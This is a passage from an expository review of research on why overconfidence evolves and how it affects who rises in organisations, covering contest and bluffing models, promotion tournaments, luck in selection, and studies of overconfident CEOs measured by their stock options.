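If the prize is worth as much as a fight costs, a population in which two-thirds of the players are overconfident can last, but so can an unbiased one. The model does not determine which will appear.

Johnson and Fowler also examined normally distributed errors, in which small mistakes are common and large ones rare. Overconfidence then needs a much smaller prize. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013), in *The evolution of error*, put the threshold for r/c at about 0.7. A rough calculation shows why. When errors vary smoothly, a slight bias mostly changes decisions in close contests, where the rival claims about half the time. If the player is stronger, an extra claim earns r − c/2 on average. If she is weaker, it earns r/2 − c/2, because she gets the prize only when the rival doesn't claim it. The average of the two is positive when r/c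 is above 2/3. With errors of exactly ±ε, the bias also led to hopeless fights against clearly stronger rivals, so the prize had to be larger to compensate.

In the model, when r/c is above 3/2, the bias that lasts equals the size of the error in judging rivals, so people who can judge their rivals only roughly should overrate themselves a lot. If everyone could judge their rivals' strength perfectly, there would be no mistaken retreats to exploit, and overconfidence would only lead players into fights they lost.

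But overconfidence can spread through a population and leave everyone worse off. In the example with a prize of 2 and a fight that costs 1, consider the pairs whose real strengths differ by less than 1, and suppose every difference in this range is equally common. Players in these pairs earn 0.75 on average if everyone is unbiased, but only 0.5 if everyone overrates themselves by 0.5, because they fight much more often, even though they waste fewer prizes. A player who became realistic alone would earn even less, because she would lose more in prizes than she saved in fights. By the same calculation, an entirely overconfident population does worse than an unbiased one until the prize is worth more than six times the cost of a fight.

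### Winning prizes without winning respect

Rivals in this model never see how confident a player is. The bias k affects only the player's own decision. Her rival gives way because of an error in judging the player's real strength, and that error is unrelated to the player's confidence. Confidence also does not make the player stronger, more persistent or more persuasive. The model therefore explains how overconfident people could win more prizes, but not why anyone would admire them.

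This makes it a poor fit for the group experiments, where partners rated one another's competence, and a better fit for contests in which people have to put themselves forward. Suppose two colleagues each want to run a new project, and both would find an open contest unpleasant. If one wrongly assumes the other is the stronger candidate and stays silent, the other gets the project, even if their manager judges both accurately. Mayoral and colleagues raised the same possibility in their work on seeking high-status positions. The overconfident colleague gains power, possibly with no increase in status.

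The comparison has limits. In the model, the stronger player always wins an open contest, whereas a promotion panel can pick the wrong person, and a confident manner might mislead it. Players also meet only once and have no reputations. In a workplace, colleagues may stop giving way to someone who keeps starting contests and losing them, or stop wanting to work with her at all. The ratio r/c is also hard to measure for a promotion, because the promotion's value and the cost of competing for it come in such different forms. Without that measurement, one can easily explain any amount of overconfidence afterwards by supposing that the prize must have been large enough.

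The model also does not separate kinds of overconfidence very well. A player who overrates herself by 0.5 behaves exactly like one who underrates every rival by 0.5, and both errors are overplacement. An overprecise person would not necessarily be more likely to claim the prize.

### Adding bluff

In real contests people do try to look stronger than they are. Li, Szolnoki and colleagues (2016), in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game*, gave each player two separate tendencies that could both evolve. Overconfidence, α (alpha), raises a player's opinion of her own strength, and bluffing, β (beta), raises the strength she displays to others. Real ability and both tendencies normally lie between 0 and 1. A player claims the prize if her own strength, as she sees it, is greater than the strength her rival displays:

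claim if real ability + α > rival's real ability + rival's β − δ

The last term, δ (delta), is how much everyone discounts what rivals display. When it is positive, people are quick to call one another's bluff, and fights are common. When it is negative, everyone is too cautious.

The two tendencies together can help a player when neither would help her alone. Suppose δ is zero and a player of ability 0.5 meets an accurate, honest rival of ability 0.6.

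| The weaker player's tendencies | Does she claim? | Does her rival claim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Her rival takes the prize |
| Bluffs by 0.3 | No | No | Nobody takes it |
| Overrates herself by 0.3 | Yes | Yes | They fight and she loses |
| Both | Yes | No | She takes the prize |

A weaker player must both bluff and be overconfident to take the prize. If she only bluffs, she scares off her rival but doesn't claim the prize because she still thinks she is weaker, while overconfidence alone gets her into a fight she can't win. This differs from the theory that people deceive themselves to persuade others, because here a player can bluff equally well whether or not she believes the bluff.

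Li and colleagues placed between 10,000 and 100,000 simulated players on networks, where each competed with her neighbours. A player sometimes copied a neighbour's level of overconfidence or bluffing, and she was more likely to do so if the neighbour had earned more:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + exp[(own earnings − neighbour's earnings) / 0.1])

With equal earnings the chance is 50%. If the neighbour has earned 0.1 more, it rises to about 73%. Players can also be punished. With probability p, a player who loses a fight drops to the lowest levels of overconfidence and bluffing found anywhere in the population, but she keeps her earnings.

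Without punishment, the players who bluffed least disappeared first. Once the remaining players were all bluffing heavily, the more overconfident among them did better, and the population settled at high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence. This order makes sense because a player loses nothing by making a bluff and is never worse off when a rival gives way to it, while overconfidence leads to lost fights. But when everyone else exaggerates, a player who sees herself accurately gives way too often, and an inflated opinion of herself partly offsets her rivals' inflated displays.

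With punishment, the population never settled. Modest, honest players coexisted with moderately overconfident players who bluffed a lot. Bluffing always ended up higher than overconfidence and took more punishment to suppress. The discount δ mattered more than the probability of punishment, because punishment is possible only after a lost fight, and players who are reluctant to fight seldom expose one another. When δ was negative, overconfidence and bluffing both rose to their maximum.

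Stronger players became more overconfident and bluffed more than weaker ones. They usually won the fights their claims provoked, so they were less likely to lose and be punished. If something similar happens in organisations, the most overconfident people may often be the most able, and followers who see confidence and ability together will have some reason to trust confidence.

Giving each player more neighbours in the network raised bluffing and slightly lowered overconfidence. Bluffing was also more common in networks where a few players had very many connections, though strong punishment was more effective against overconfidence in those networks.

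The benefit-to-cost ratio determines the outcome in Johnson and Fowler's model, but in Li and colleagues' model it had no noticeable effect on overconfidence, and bluffing fell slightly as the ratio rose. Li and colleagues removed the random errors in judging rivals, added bluffing, and let players copy only their neighbours, and any of these changes could explain the difference. The threshold of 3/2 therefore depends on the specific rules of Johnson and Fowler's model. In both models, overconfidence can spread when people are uncertain about their rivals' real strength and seldom find out.

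### Simulated states at war

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune favours the bold*, simulated wars between neighbouring states that could conquer one another, so winning one contest affected the next. Some states overestimated their own power, some underestimated it and some judged it correctly. The overconfident states came to dominate.

The researchers give three reasons. Overconfident states tried to conquer their neighbours more often and so gathered more resources, which would have helped them in later wars. They were also more likely to attack the same weak state at the same time, which forced it to divide its defences. Finally, under the rule that states attacked only if they seemed overwhelmingly stronger, unbiased and underconfident states passed up many wars they would probably have won.

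Suppose that every state attacks only when it believes it has at least three times its neighbour's power. A state with twice its neighbour's power would probably win, but it doesn't attack if it judges its power accurately. If it overestimates its power by half, it believes it is three times as powerful and attacks.

This explains why the bias helped but weakens the case that it was necessary. The unbiased states did badly partly because their rule for attacking was too cautious for their world. A state with an accurate view of its power and a lower threshold for attack would have fought the same wars. The simulation measures success by survival and conquest, and it would be a mistake to take it as advice. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman allow that overconfidence may no longer benefit modern states, even if past success helped to spread it.

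### Biased beliefs or biased decisions

The same difficulty applies to the original model. Moving k to the other side of the rule gives:

claim if θ(own) > θ(rival) + error − k

A player who follows this version judges her own strength accurately but claims the prize unless her rival seems stronger by more than k. She makes the same choices as the overconfident player in every contest, so she earns the same fitness. Natural selection acts on what people do, so in the model it could not favour either player over the other.

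The second player's behaviour is reasonable. In the earlier example (r = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.5), suppose that a player who judges herself accurately meets an unbiased rival who seems stronger by 0.3. Given the error, the rival is actually either weaker by 0.2 or stronger by 0.8, with about equal probability. Claiming gains 1.5 on average if the rival is weaker and loses 1 if the rival is stronger. The average is +0.25, so claiming is better than giving way. If the rival seems stronger by 0.7, the average is −0.25 and giving way is better. An accurate player who allows for her own errors therefore does best by claiming whenever her rival seems stronger by less than 0.5. The overconfident player does the same without any calculation.

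van Veelen and Nowak raised this point when the model came out. They describe overconfidence as a short cut that combines a crude rule with a bias to reach the right decision, and they note that a perfectly rational player could reach it without the bias. In their view, further evidence would have to decide which of the two describes people better.

Two years later, Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013) took the objection further in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*. They distinguish cognitive biases, which are distortions in belief, from outcome biases, which are distortions in the results of decisions. An outcome bias is by definition worse than the best available behaviour, but a cognitive bias can be part of the best behaviour if the rest of the mind compensates for it. Johnson and Fowler showed that claiming more prizes than a crude rule would recommend can be advantageous.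 To explain why people hold false beliefs, they would also need to show why evolution distorted the belief rather than replacing the crude rule. Marshall and colleagues think such a theory has to study the mechanisms that produce behaviour and how their limits evolved.

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, had already identified a similar gap in error management theory, which holds that evolution favours whichever mistakes are less harmful. The theory can explain biased beliefs only if something prevents people from forming accurate beliefs and acting sensibly on them.

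Johnson, Fowler and two colleagues replied in the same journal issue as Marshall's paper, placing the contest model within error management theory. A smoke alarm that goes off when somebody burns toast is a nuisance, but one that stays silent in a fire can be fatal, so engineers make alarms very sensitive. In a contest, a player who claims a prize from a stronger rival ends up losing a fight, while one who gives way to a weaker rival misses a prize they could have won. If the prize is valuable enough, a player should lean towards claiming it.

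They accept that someone with good information could get the same results by adopting a bolder or more cautious policy while keeping accurate beliefs. They note that the overconfident players in the model behave exactly like fully informed rational players with a particular taste for risk. They answer that people have limited information and limited ability to process it, and that evolution modifies existing minds rather than producing new ones from scratch. A distorted belief might take the brain less effort to produce, allow faster decisions, or be easier to evolve from existing mental machinery. It might also be the best improvement within reach, if getting to a better design would have meant passing through worse ones.

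These are reasonable possibilities, but they do not show that overconfidence evolved in this way. The smoke alarm is a better example of a biased decision than of a biased belief, since it has a low threshold for sounding and no beliefs about fires. The argument that a biased belief is easier for a brain to store or use is also weak for this particular model. Adding a constant to one's own apparent strength takes a single number, but so does adding the same constant to the threshold for giving way, and it isn't obvious why the first would be easier. The argument from history is more plausible. If our ancestors already had a strong tendency to fight whenever they felt stronger, a change that made them feel stronger may have been more likely to arise than a change in the tendency itself. Nobody has direct evidence about which change was available.

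Experiments can at least test whether people's beliefs are inflated when there is no prize to claim. In Schwardmann and van der Weele's Munich experiment, even the control group, who had no interview to prepare for, overrated themselves when paid to be honest. People with accurate beliefs and a bold decision rule would not have done so. So at least some overconfidence is in people's beliefs, as Johnson and Fowler assumed, although other theories also predict this.

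Other evidence fits these models less well. A fixed upward bias should make people think they outrank others on hard tasks as well as easy ones, but Moore and Healy found that people taking hard quizzes tended to underestimate how they ranked against others. They traced this error to people's uncertainty about others, which also counts against the prediction that uncertainty about rivals makes people overrate themselves.

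### Whether the bias appears where it should pay

A false belief about one's ability also affects more decisions than a rule of acting boldly does. Someone could learn to be bold about claiming desk space and careful about buying shares, but if she overestimates her ability, that belief may affect both decisions. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a bias evolved for one kind of problem can cause trouble in another, and that the consequences of mistakes today may be very different from those our ancestors faced.

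They also expect risk-taking to increase when time is short, when the prize is larger or when success becomes more likely. Small birds take more risks to find food as evening approaches, because they need enough energy to survive the night. But a bird could do this by becoming more willing to take risks, without changing its view of the danger, so examples like this do not settle the argument about beliefs.

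Error management theory predicts overconfidence where success would bring large gains and failure only small losses. Anneli Jefferson, a philosopher, argues that this explanation of unrealistic optimism has conceptual problems and that some of the evidence contradicts it. One difficulty is that healthy people tend to underestimate their vulnerability to risk, as van Veelen and Nowak mention, and many such mistakes are harmful. A person who wrongly thinks she is unlikely to fall ill may skip a test that would have saved her life. The smoke-alarm principle would instead predict excessive worry about illness.

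In the contest model, overconfidence helps because it makes people act. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, could cancel this effect, because a loss-averse player would give extra weight to what she could lose in a fight and claim less often. Dawson and de Meza, in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, propose that the two biases evolved together. They start from the failure of one theory, that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, to explain why listeners believe sincere people when so many sincere people are wrong.

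The University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* explains overconfidence as a costly signal, which is credible because it burdens the sender, as a peacock's tail does. Overconfidence leads people to make bad decisions, and loss aversion prevents the worst of these but not all the harm. Other people seldom see this caution, so the overconfident person still appears confident.

Dawson and de Meza disagree with Johnson and Fowler about where the benefit comes from. For Johnson and Fowler, overconfident people gain by claiming prizes that accurate people would leave alone, whether or not anyone notices their confidence. For Dawson and de Meza, overconfident people are hurt by the extra risks they take but gain from the impression their confidence makes. An experiment could test the two accounts by hiding players' confidence from their rivals. If overconfident players still won more,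 that would support Johnson and Fowler. If their advantage appeared only when rivals could see their confidence, that would support Dawson and de Meza, as well as the status-enhancement account.

Overconfident people could also reach the top even if overconfidence gives them no advantage on average. Van Veelen and Nowak give the example of gamblers who think they are good at roulette. As a group they lose money, but the biggest winners will be people who played often, and those who believe in their own skill play the most.

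## Models of promotion by results

Employees of companies that promote whoever has the best results are in a similar position to van Veelen and Nowak's roulette players. People who overrate themselves tend to take bigger risks, so they produce more than their share of both the best and the worst results. They can therefore be promoted even if nobody admires their manner or backs down from a contest with them.

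### Why the top result often belongs to a risk-taker

Suppose that ten managers compete for one promotion, and the company gives it to whoever earns the most. Each can settle for a safe result of 0 or take on a project that earns 3 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise loses 1. On average, the project loses money:

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2

Seven managers see this and play safe. The other three overrate their ability to make the project work, and take it on. Their error can be small, because anyone who puts the chance of success above 25% expects a profit. If the three projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

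1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

An overconfident manager has the best result in 49% of tournaments, although only 30% of managers are overconfident. When nine of thirty managers are overconfident, the figure rises to 87%.

| | Ten managers | Thirty managers |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident managers | 3 | 9 |
| Chance that one of them has the best result | 49% | 87% |
| Each overconfident manager's chance of promotion | 16% | 10% |
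| Each cautious manager's chance of promotion | 7% | 0.6% |
| Company's average loss on the projects | 0.6 | 1.8 |

*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a more general version that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991. In it, firms differ in their average performance and in how much that performance varies. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less, and the firm with the most variable results becomes more likely to win. Weak firms then have a reason to gamble, because they have little other hope of finishing first.

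The same reasoning applies to managers who see themselves accurately. If one of the seven cautious managers cared only about promotion, she could raise her chance from 7% to 15% by knowingly taking the bad project. The tournament rewards risk-taking, whether it comes from overconfidence, ambition or a taste for gambling. A company that promotes on results will therefore promote some managers who are overconfident and some who took the risk knowingly.

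Even a long record may not show that the overconfident managers are choosing badly. If every manager faced the same choice twenty times, with fresh luck each time, the three overconfident managers would lose an average of 4 each, but there would still be a 48% chance that at least one of them was ahead of all the cautious managers. After 100 projects the chance would be 24%. The project loses only a little on average and its results vary widely, so the losses take a long time to outweigh luck, though they would do so sooner if the project were worse.

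Penalties for losses can deter managers from taking the project, provided they care about the penalty. A manager who thinks the project has a 30% chance of success expects to gain 0.2, so an extra charge of 0.3 for each failure would deter her. Only a charge of more than 2 would deter a manager who thinks it has a 50% chance. Penalties therefore deter mildly overconfident people before extremely overconfident ones, and a charge large enough to deter the second group would also stop accurate managers from taking projects that really have a 40% chance.

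### Why a sensible board promotes overconfident managers

*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) shows that a board acting purely in shareholders' interests can deliberately favor overconfident managers. In the paper's model, managers compete to become chief executive. The board cannot see their ability or how much risk they took, so it judges them by their results. Overconfident managers are too sure of their information and underestimate risks, and they sometimes make investments that destroy value. The board is still more likely to promote them than rational managers.

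Adding a difference in ability to the tournament shows why. Suppose half of all managers are able and would succeed with the project 30% of the time, while the rest would succeed 10% of the time. The average is still 20%. If a manager's project succeeds, the probability that she is able is:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75

A cautious manager's result of 0 is no evidence of her ability, so the probability that she is able is still 50%, compared with about 44% for a manager whose project failed. A board that wants an able chief executive should therefore choose the winner, even if it suspects that she is overconfident.

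Judging decisions instead of outcomes would only partly change this. A board that examined the project beforehand would know that taking it was a mistake, but a success would still be evidence of ability. The board could do better by giving every candidate the same risky assignment. It would learn as much from each success, and managers would gain no advantage from volunteering. Testing ten managers with this project would cost the company an average of 2.

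Overconfidence can also benefit shareholders once a manager becomes chief executive. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, while a chief executive has much of her wealth and reputation tied up in one, so she may be more cautious than they want. With the payoffs above, shareholders gain on average from any project with more than a 25% chance of success. Suppose a cautious chief executive insists on a 35% chance. If she overestimates every project's chances by 10 percentage points, she approves exactly the projects shareholders want. If she overestimates them by 25 points, she also approves projects with a 10% chance, which lose 0.6 on average.

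Goel and Thakor similarly find that overconfidence in a risk-averse chief executive increases the company's value up to a point, then reduces it. The board therefore dismisses very diffident chief executives, who pass up good investments, and very overconfident ones, who make bad investments. Some of those it dismisses may have won the job through the same risk-taking that later gets them removed.

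In the model, an overconfident chief executive minds risk less and also spends too little on gathering information, which makes sense if she thinks she already knows the answer. Someone who was comfortable with risk but judged her own knowledge accurately would still want that information. Companies might therefore do better to correct excessive caution through pay than by appointing an overconfident leader. They could use share options, for example, which gain value when a risk succeeds but cannot fall below zero when it fails. The case for an overconfident leader is strongest where pay cannot correct the caution.

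### When the very best performers are not the most able

In the tournament with two levels of ability, the winner was more likely than anyone else to have the higher ability. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that this can stop being true at the very top. In their model, performance depends on merit and on how much early luck is amplified, as when a song gets played because it is already popular. People differ less in merit than in how much their luck is amplified. The most extreme successes therefore come mostly from amplified luck, and people just below the top have the highest expected merit.

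*A normative theory of luck* reports evidence from music and earnings. Liu analyzed 8,297 acts on the US Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008 and found that acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had reached positions 22 to 30 had the best predicted rank for their next single. Keuschnigg and colleagues found in 2023 that the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. Both patterns are what the model predicts, although neither a follow-up single nor a cognitive test measures every aspect of merit.

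*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a simpler model that makes the reason easier to see. A firm's performance is its skill, which is either 1 or 0 with equal probability, plus luck. If luck follows a normal distribution, extreme luck is so rare that a very high result almost proves high skill. Extreme luck is much more common if the distribution has a long tail. To reach a result of 10, a skilled firm then needs luck of 9 and an unskilled firm needs luck of 10, which are almost equally likely, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. The probabilities below are calculated from the paper's two distributions of luck.

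| Firm's result | Chance of high skill, normal luck | Chance of high skill, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 33% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 55% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Just over 50% |

When luck is long-tailed, the top-performing firms are less likely to be skilled than firms with good but unremarkable results, though they are still no worse than average.

The researchers then simulated 50 firms and replaced the worst-performing 10% in every period. When luck was long-tailed and each firm kept its initial luck, the share of skilled firms first rose and then fell back towards 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than those that had survived 20. When each firm's luck was redrawn every period, the share of skilled firms kept rising, even with long tails.

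A longer record is therefore useful only if each new result is reasonably independent of the earlier ones. Managers' results often aren't. A manager who gets lucky early on may be given better assignments, a bigger budget and stronger staff, which all improve her later results. Much of her long record then reflects the same piece of luck.

Repeated selection also makes differences in ability harder to detect. Each round removes the weakest candidates, so those who remain are able but similar, and chance decides more of what happens next. In a 1977 study of Wisconsin school superintendents, March and March found that the chances of moving up or out hardly varied from one person to another.

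These models don't include overconfidence, and in the 2017 model, skill is unrelated to risk-taking. But if overconfident managers take more risks, they will be especially common among managers with the most extreme results. A board that assumes the candidate with the best record is the most able will then tend to choose risk-takers and overrate them. It could instead treat all candidates above a high standard as equally good and choose among them on other grounds, or even at random.

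### What groups gain from people who ignore the herd

Shareholders can benefit from an overconfident chief executive, and Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, explain how a whole group can benefit from some overconfident members. They start from the premise that people who can see one another's choices often copy them, so the group never learns what each person privately knows.

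Suppose that people choose one after another between two markets, A and B. Each has private evidence that favours the better market 60% of the time, and each can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the first two people choose A, the third should choose A even when her own evidence favours B, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If people follow their own evidence whenever the rest is evenly balanced, a long line of them will end up in the worse market about 31% of the time:

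0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

If 101 people each voted according to their own evidence, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Now suppose that the third person is overconfident, trusts her own evidence and chooses B. Nobody who weighed the evidence properly would have done that, so the others can tell that her evidence favoured B. This cancels out one of the first two choices, and the fourth person can use her own evidence again. But the third person's market is the better one only 40% of the time, whereas she would have been right 60% of the time if she had copied the others.

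In Bernardo and Welch's evolutionary model, overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs, make more mistakes and die more often, but the information they reveal helps everyone else. The best proportion of entrepreneurs depends on the group's size, how overconfident they are and how accurate people's private information is. The proportion that lasts depends on both the benefit to the group and the harm to the entrepreneurs.

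*Overconfidence and diversification* argues that employers who dislike risk may prefer agents who overestimate the accuracy of their private information, because such agents help diversify the employer's risk. If every analyst at a bank follows the same public forecast, they are all wrong at the same time, whereas analysts who trust their own research tend to be wrong at different times. This may help explain why successful analysts tend to be overconfident.

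Bernardo and Welch's model is better at explaining why overconfident people persist than why they rise. A group can learn from an entrepreneur's choices without putting her in charge, and putting her in charge could destroy the benefit. In Locke and Anderson's experiments, a confident supervisor led people to abandon good evidence of their own, whereas the entrepreneurs in the model give their group evidence it would otherwise lack. A group can also get that evidence without relying on anyone's overconfidence if its members write down what they know before they hear what others think, which prevents herding.

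### Working harder because effort seems to pay

Some overconfident people may get better results because they work harder. *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes* (Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler, 2025) models two junior employees, A and B, who compete for one senior job. Their abilities come from the same distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, and neither knows their own ability. A wrongly believes that his ability comes from a better distribution. In the numerical example below, he expects it to be 0.67. Everyone else knows that he is overconfident.

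Each employee's output depends on effort multiplied by ability:

output = fixed amount + sensitivity × effort × ability

Because A overrates his ability, he thinks extra effort will raise his output more than it will, so he works harder. The firm sees both employees' output and promotes the one who will be more productive in the senior job. Productivity in that job depends on ability and on skills learned through work. Rival firms see only who got the promotion and bid for both employees on that basis.

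| Outcome in one numerical example | Overconfident A | Accurate B |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.324 | 0.308 |
| Chance of promotion | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Average ability when promoted | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| Average productivity when promoted | 1.305 | 1.294 |
| Average wage when promoted | 2.261 | 2.259 |
| Average wage when not promoted | 2.194 | 2.192 |

To win, B must be able enough to overcome A's extra effort, so when she does win she is on average the more able of the two. But A is more productive when he wins, because he has learned more on the job, so the firm is right to promote him, unlike a company that mistakes a lucky gamble for skill.

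A's advantage is small, and much smaller than he expects, since he thinks his chance of promotion is 69.8%. He also works harder than B, though in this example he still ends up better off. When Bastani and colleagues assume that employees learn only a quarter as much from a given effort, A's chance of promotion falls to 51.1%, and he ends up slightly worse off than B and slightly worse off than if neither had been overconfident. If effort adds the same amount to output whatever a person's ability, A and B work equally hard and A's advantage disappears.

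The researchers use the model to explain part of the gap between men's and women's careers, since many studies find that men are more overconfident. They suggest that limiting working hours could narrow the gap. Longer records would not remove A's advantage, because his extra work and the skills he gains from it are real. Accurate feedback might remove it. Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch found in 2019 that informing workers about their abilities reduced the extra effort caused by overconfidence. But an employer that benefits from this effort may have little reason to provide the feedback.

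## Records of who rises in firms, workplaces and politics

If the models of promotion are right, overconfident people should be unusually common at the top of real organisations. But finding them there would not prove that overconfidence helped them rise. Overconfident people may apply for senior jobs more often, the people choosing among candidates may prefer them, or leaders may become overconfident only after gaining power. The most useful studies therefore measure confidence before a promotion and compare the person who got the job with others who could have had it.

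### Stock options as a sign of overconfidence

Few executives would agree to take a test of overconfidence, so finance researchers infer it from how executives handle their own money. Companies often pay senior staff partly in stock options, which give them the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an executive can buy shares at $50 and they now trade at $100. She could make $50 a share today. If she waits, she may make more or lose the gain, and her salary and reputation already depend on the same company. A cautious person would take the money and invest it elsewhere, so someone who waits seems unusually sure that the share price will keep rising. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate introduced measures based on this reasoning in 2005.

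Banerjee, Dai and colleagues used one to study promotions in *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020). For each executive they calculated:

confidence = average gain per option she could use now / share price

A study of 10,595 top executives of US firms from 1994 to 2016 found that companies promoting from within tended to choose a more confident candidate, according to UNSW Business School's *Succession planning checklist*.

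An earlier version, *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (2014), measures the effect for the years up to 2011. Companies that promoted from within had about four candidates each, so a typical candidate had a 25% chance of becoming chief executive. A candidate whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a chance of nearly 30%. The paper compared executives of the same company, holding constant their pay, shareholdings and current position. Companies with more confident executives were also less likely to look for a chief executive elsewhere.

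The researchers measured confidence before the promotion, so becoming chief executive cannot have caused it. But their score runs continuously from zero, with no cutoff for excessive confidence. The median score among the executives who won promotion was 0.151, meaning the share price was only about 18% above the price at which they could buy. A common threshold for overconfidence is 67%. By that standard, most of the new chief executives were not overconfident, and part of the advantage may have gone to people who were just less timid than their colleagues. Banerjee and colleagues report similar results with the 67% threshold, which is better evidence that boards promote people with too much confidence. They also found signs that the chance of promotion falls when confidence is very high.

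### Busy and entrenched boards

Overconfident executives had a larger advantage at companies with "busy" boards, whose directors sat on several other boards, or "entrenched" boards, whose directors were protected from removal by rules such as takeover defences. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that such boards mistake luck for skill. Overconfident executives take more risks, and companies tend to reward executives for risks that succeed more than they punish them for risks that fail. A board with enough time could find out whether a good result came from judgement or luck, but a busy one may look only at the result.

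This resembles Goel and Thakor's prediction that overconfident managers win promotion through risky successes, except that in their model even a careful board promotes them. The busy and entrenched boards may not have been making mistakes. Mistakes should have lowered their companies' value afterwards, and the 2014 version found no significant loss. It found that slow-growing, low-risk companies were also more likely to promote overconfident executives, and that large, low-risk companies gained value when they did. Some of these boards may have wanted a bolder leader. Entrenched directors might too, because they can wait for a risky investment to pay off.

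Directors may also favour people like themselves. Beavers and Mobbs (2020), in *Director overconfidence*, studied independent directors who were chief executives and identified the overconfident ones from their stock options. They suggest that these directors' influence on appointments is one way overconfident executives might gain an advantage.

### Successors to fired chief executives

Boards seem to choose a chief executive differently after firing the last one than after a retirement. Li and Tong (*Who shall succeed?*, 2022) sorted executives into overconfident, rational and diffident groups by how they handled their stock options. Boards tended to replace a retiring chief executive with someone from the same group. They tended to choose a rational successor after a firing, and also during recessions and changes of strategy.

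An earlier version, *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, covers 707 retirements and 356 firings of chief executives between 1992 and 2010. Of those fired, 41% were overconfident, compared with 26% of their successors. The overconfident share did not change significantly after retirements. The next table includes only cases in which the departing chief executive was overconfident.

| Share who were overconfident | After a retirement | After a firing |
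|---|---|---|
| Senior managers in the company | 49.5% | 43.4% |
| Successors from inside | 60.3% | 39.8% |
| Successors from outside | 45.8% | 18.4% |

After a firing, boards seem to have stopped favouring overconfident people, though the figures don't show that they avoided them. Across inside and outside appointments, about 34% of the people who replaced a fired overconfident chief executive were overconfident, almost the same as the 35% among all chief executives in the sample. Inside the company, boards chose overconfident managers slightly less often than expected from their share of managers there, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. After a retirement, boards chose them clearly more often.

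Li and Tong explain the pattern after retirements by supposing that chief executives surround themselves with like-minded subordinates and that a satisfied board then picks one of them as the successor. A board that wants a change may have few cautious managers left to promote, which would help explain why companies hired outsiders after 27.5% of firings but only 10.9% of retirements.

Part of the difference could also come from the share price. An executive counted as overconfident only if she kept options in at least two years when the shares were worth at least double what she would pay for them. No one could meet this test at a company whose shares had been falling for years, and the companies that fired their chief executives had usually done worse than their industry. The comparison with managers in the same company avoids most of this problem. Some of the departures counted as firings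 may also not have been firings, because the definition covered anyone who left before age 59 for reasons other than death and did not stay on the board.

### What the option measure captures

An executive can have good reasons to keep her options. She may want to put off tax, she may have made other trades that protect her if the shares fall, or her board may forbid her to sell. She might also know that the shares are undervalued. Malmendier and Tate found little support for this last reason, since chief executives who waited earned no more than they would have by investing in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

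Kaplan, Sørensen and Zakolyukina (2021), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, compared the option-based measure of overconfidence with skilled interviewers' assessments. A consulting firm, ghSMART, had interviewed more than 2,600 candidates for senior management jobs, typically for four hours each, and rated them on about 30 characteristics. Sixty-seven of them became chief executives of public companies. Nine of the 67 later counted as overconfident because they kept an option until its last year even though the shares were at least 40% above the purchase price.

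The interviewers had rated these nine people lower than the others on listening, openness to criticism, analytical skill and sticking to commitments. Psychologists have found similar weaknesses in overconfident people, so the measure seems to reflect overconfidence. It appears to reflect overestimation more than overprecision, because chief executives whose companies forecast higher earnings than they achieved had a similar profile, while those whose companies forecast a single figure instead of a range did not.

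But the nine also had lower ratings for general ability, so they might have kept their options too long because they hadn't worked out when to exercise them, not because they were overconfident. Kaplan and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at how companies invest. Companies with overconfident chief executives are known to tie their investment more closely to incoming cash. This remained true when the researchers controlled for ability, which suggests that the measure captures something besides low ability. With only nine people, the evidence is tentative.

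The 67% threshold, which is closer to the measure in the promotion study, did less well. It classified 25 of the 67 people as overconfident, but they differed significantly from the others on only four of 28 characteristics, and their lower ability could have been due to chance. If the errors in this measure are random, the true effect of overconfidence on promotion is probably larger than the estimate. But the estimate could be misleading if executives keep options for reasons that boards like. For example, a board may see an executive who keeps her money in the company as loyal and promote her for that.

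In the laboratory group experiments, overconfident people seemed calm and relaxed, and observers took this as a sign of competence. The ghSMART interviewers, however, rated the nine overconfident executives as less calm under pressure than the rest. Their interviews covered each candidate's whole career and asked for specific examples of past work, so they may have exposed weaknesses that a short group task leaves hidden.

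Kaplan and colleagues connect the low ability ratings with the finding that less competent people overrate themselves more. The way companies choose chief executives could produce the same pattern. For example, a company might score managers from 1 to 10 on ability and on confidence, and promote anyone whose scores add up to at least 15. A manager with an ability of 10 would need a confidence of only 5, while one with an ability of 6 would need at least 9. Among the people promoted, the less able would tend to be more confident, even if the two qualities were unrelated among managers overall. If selection did produce the pattern, the low ratings are a sign that confidence helped some less able people reach the top.

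### Putting oneself forward

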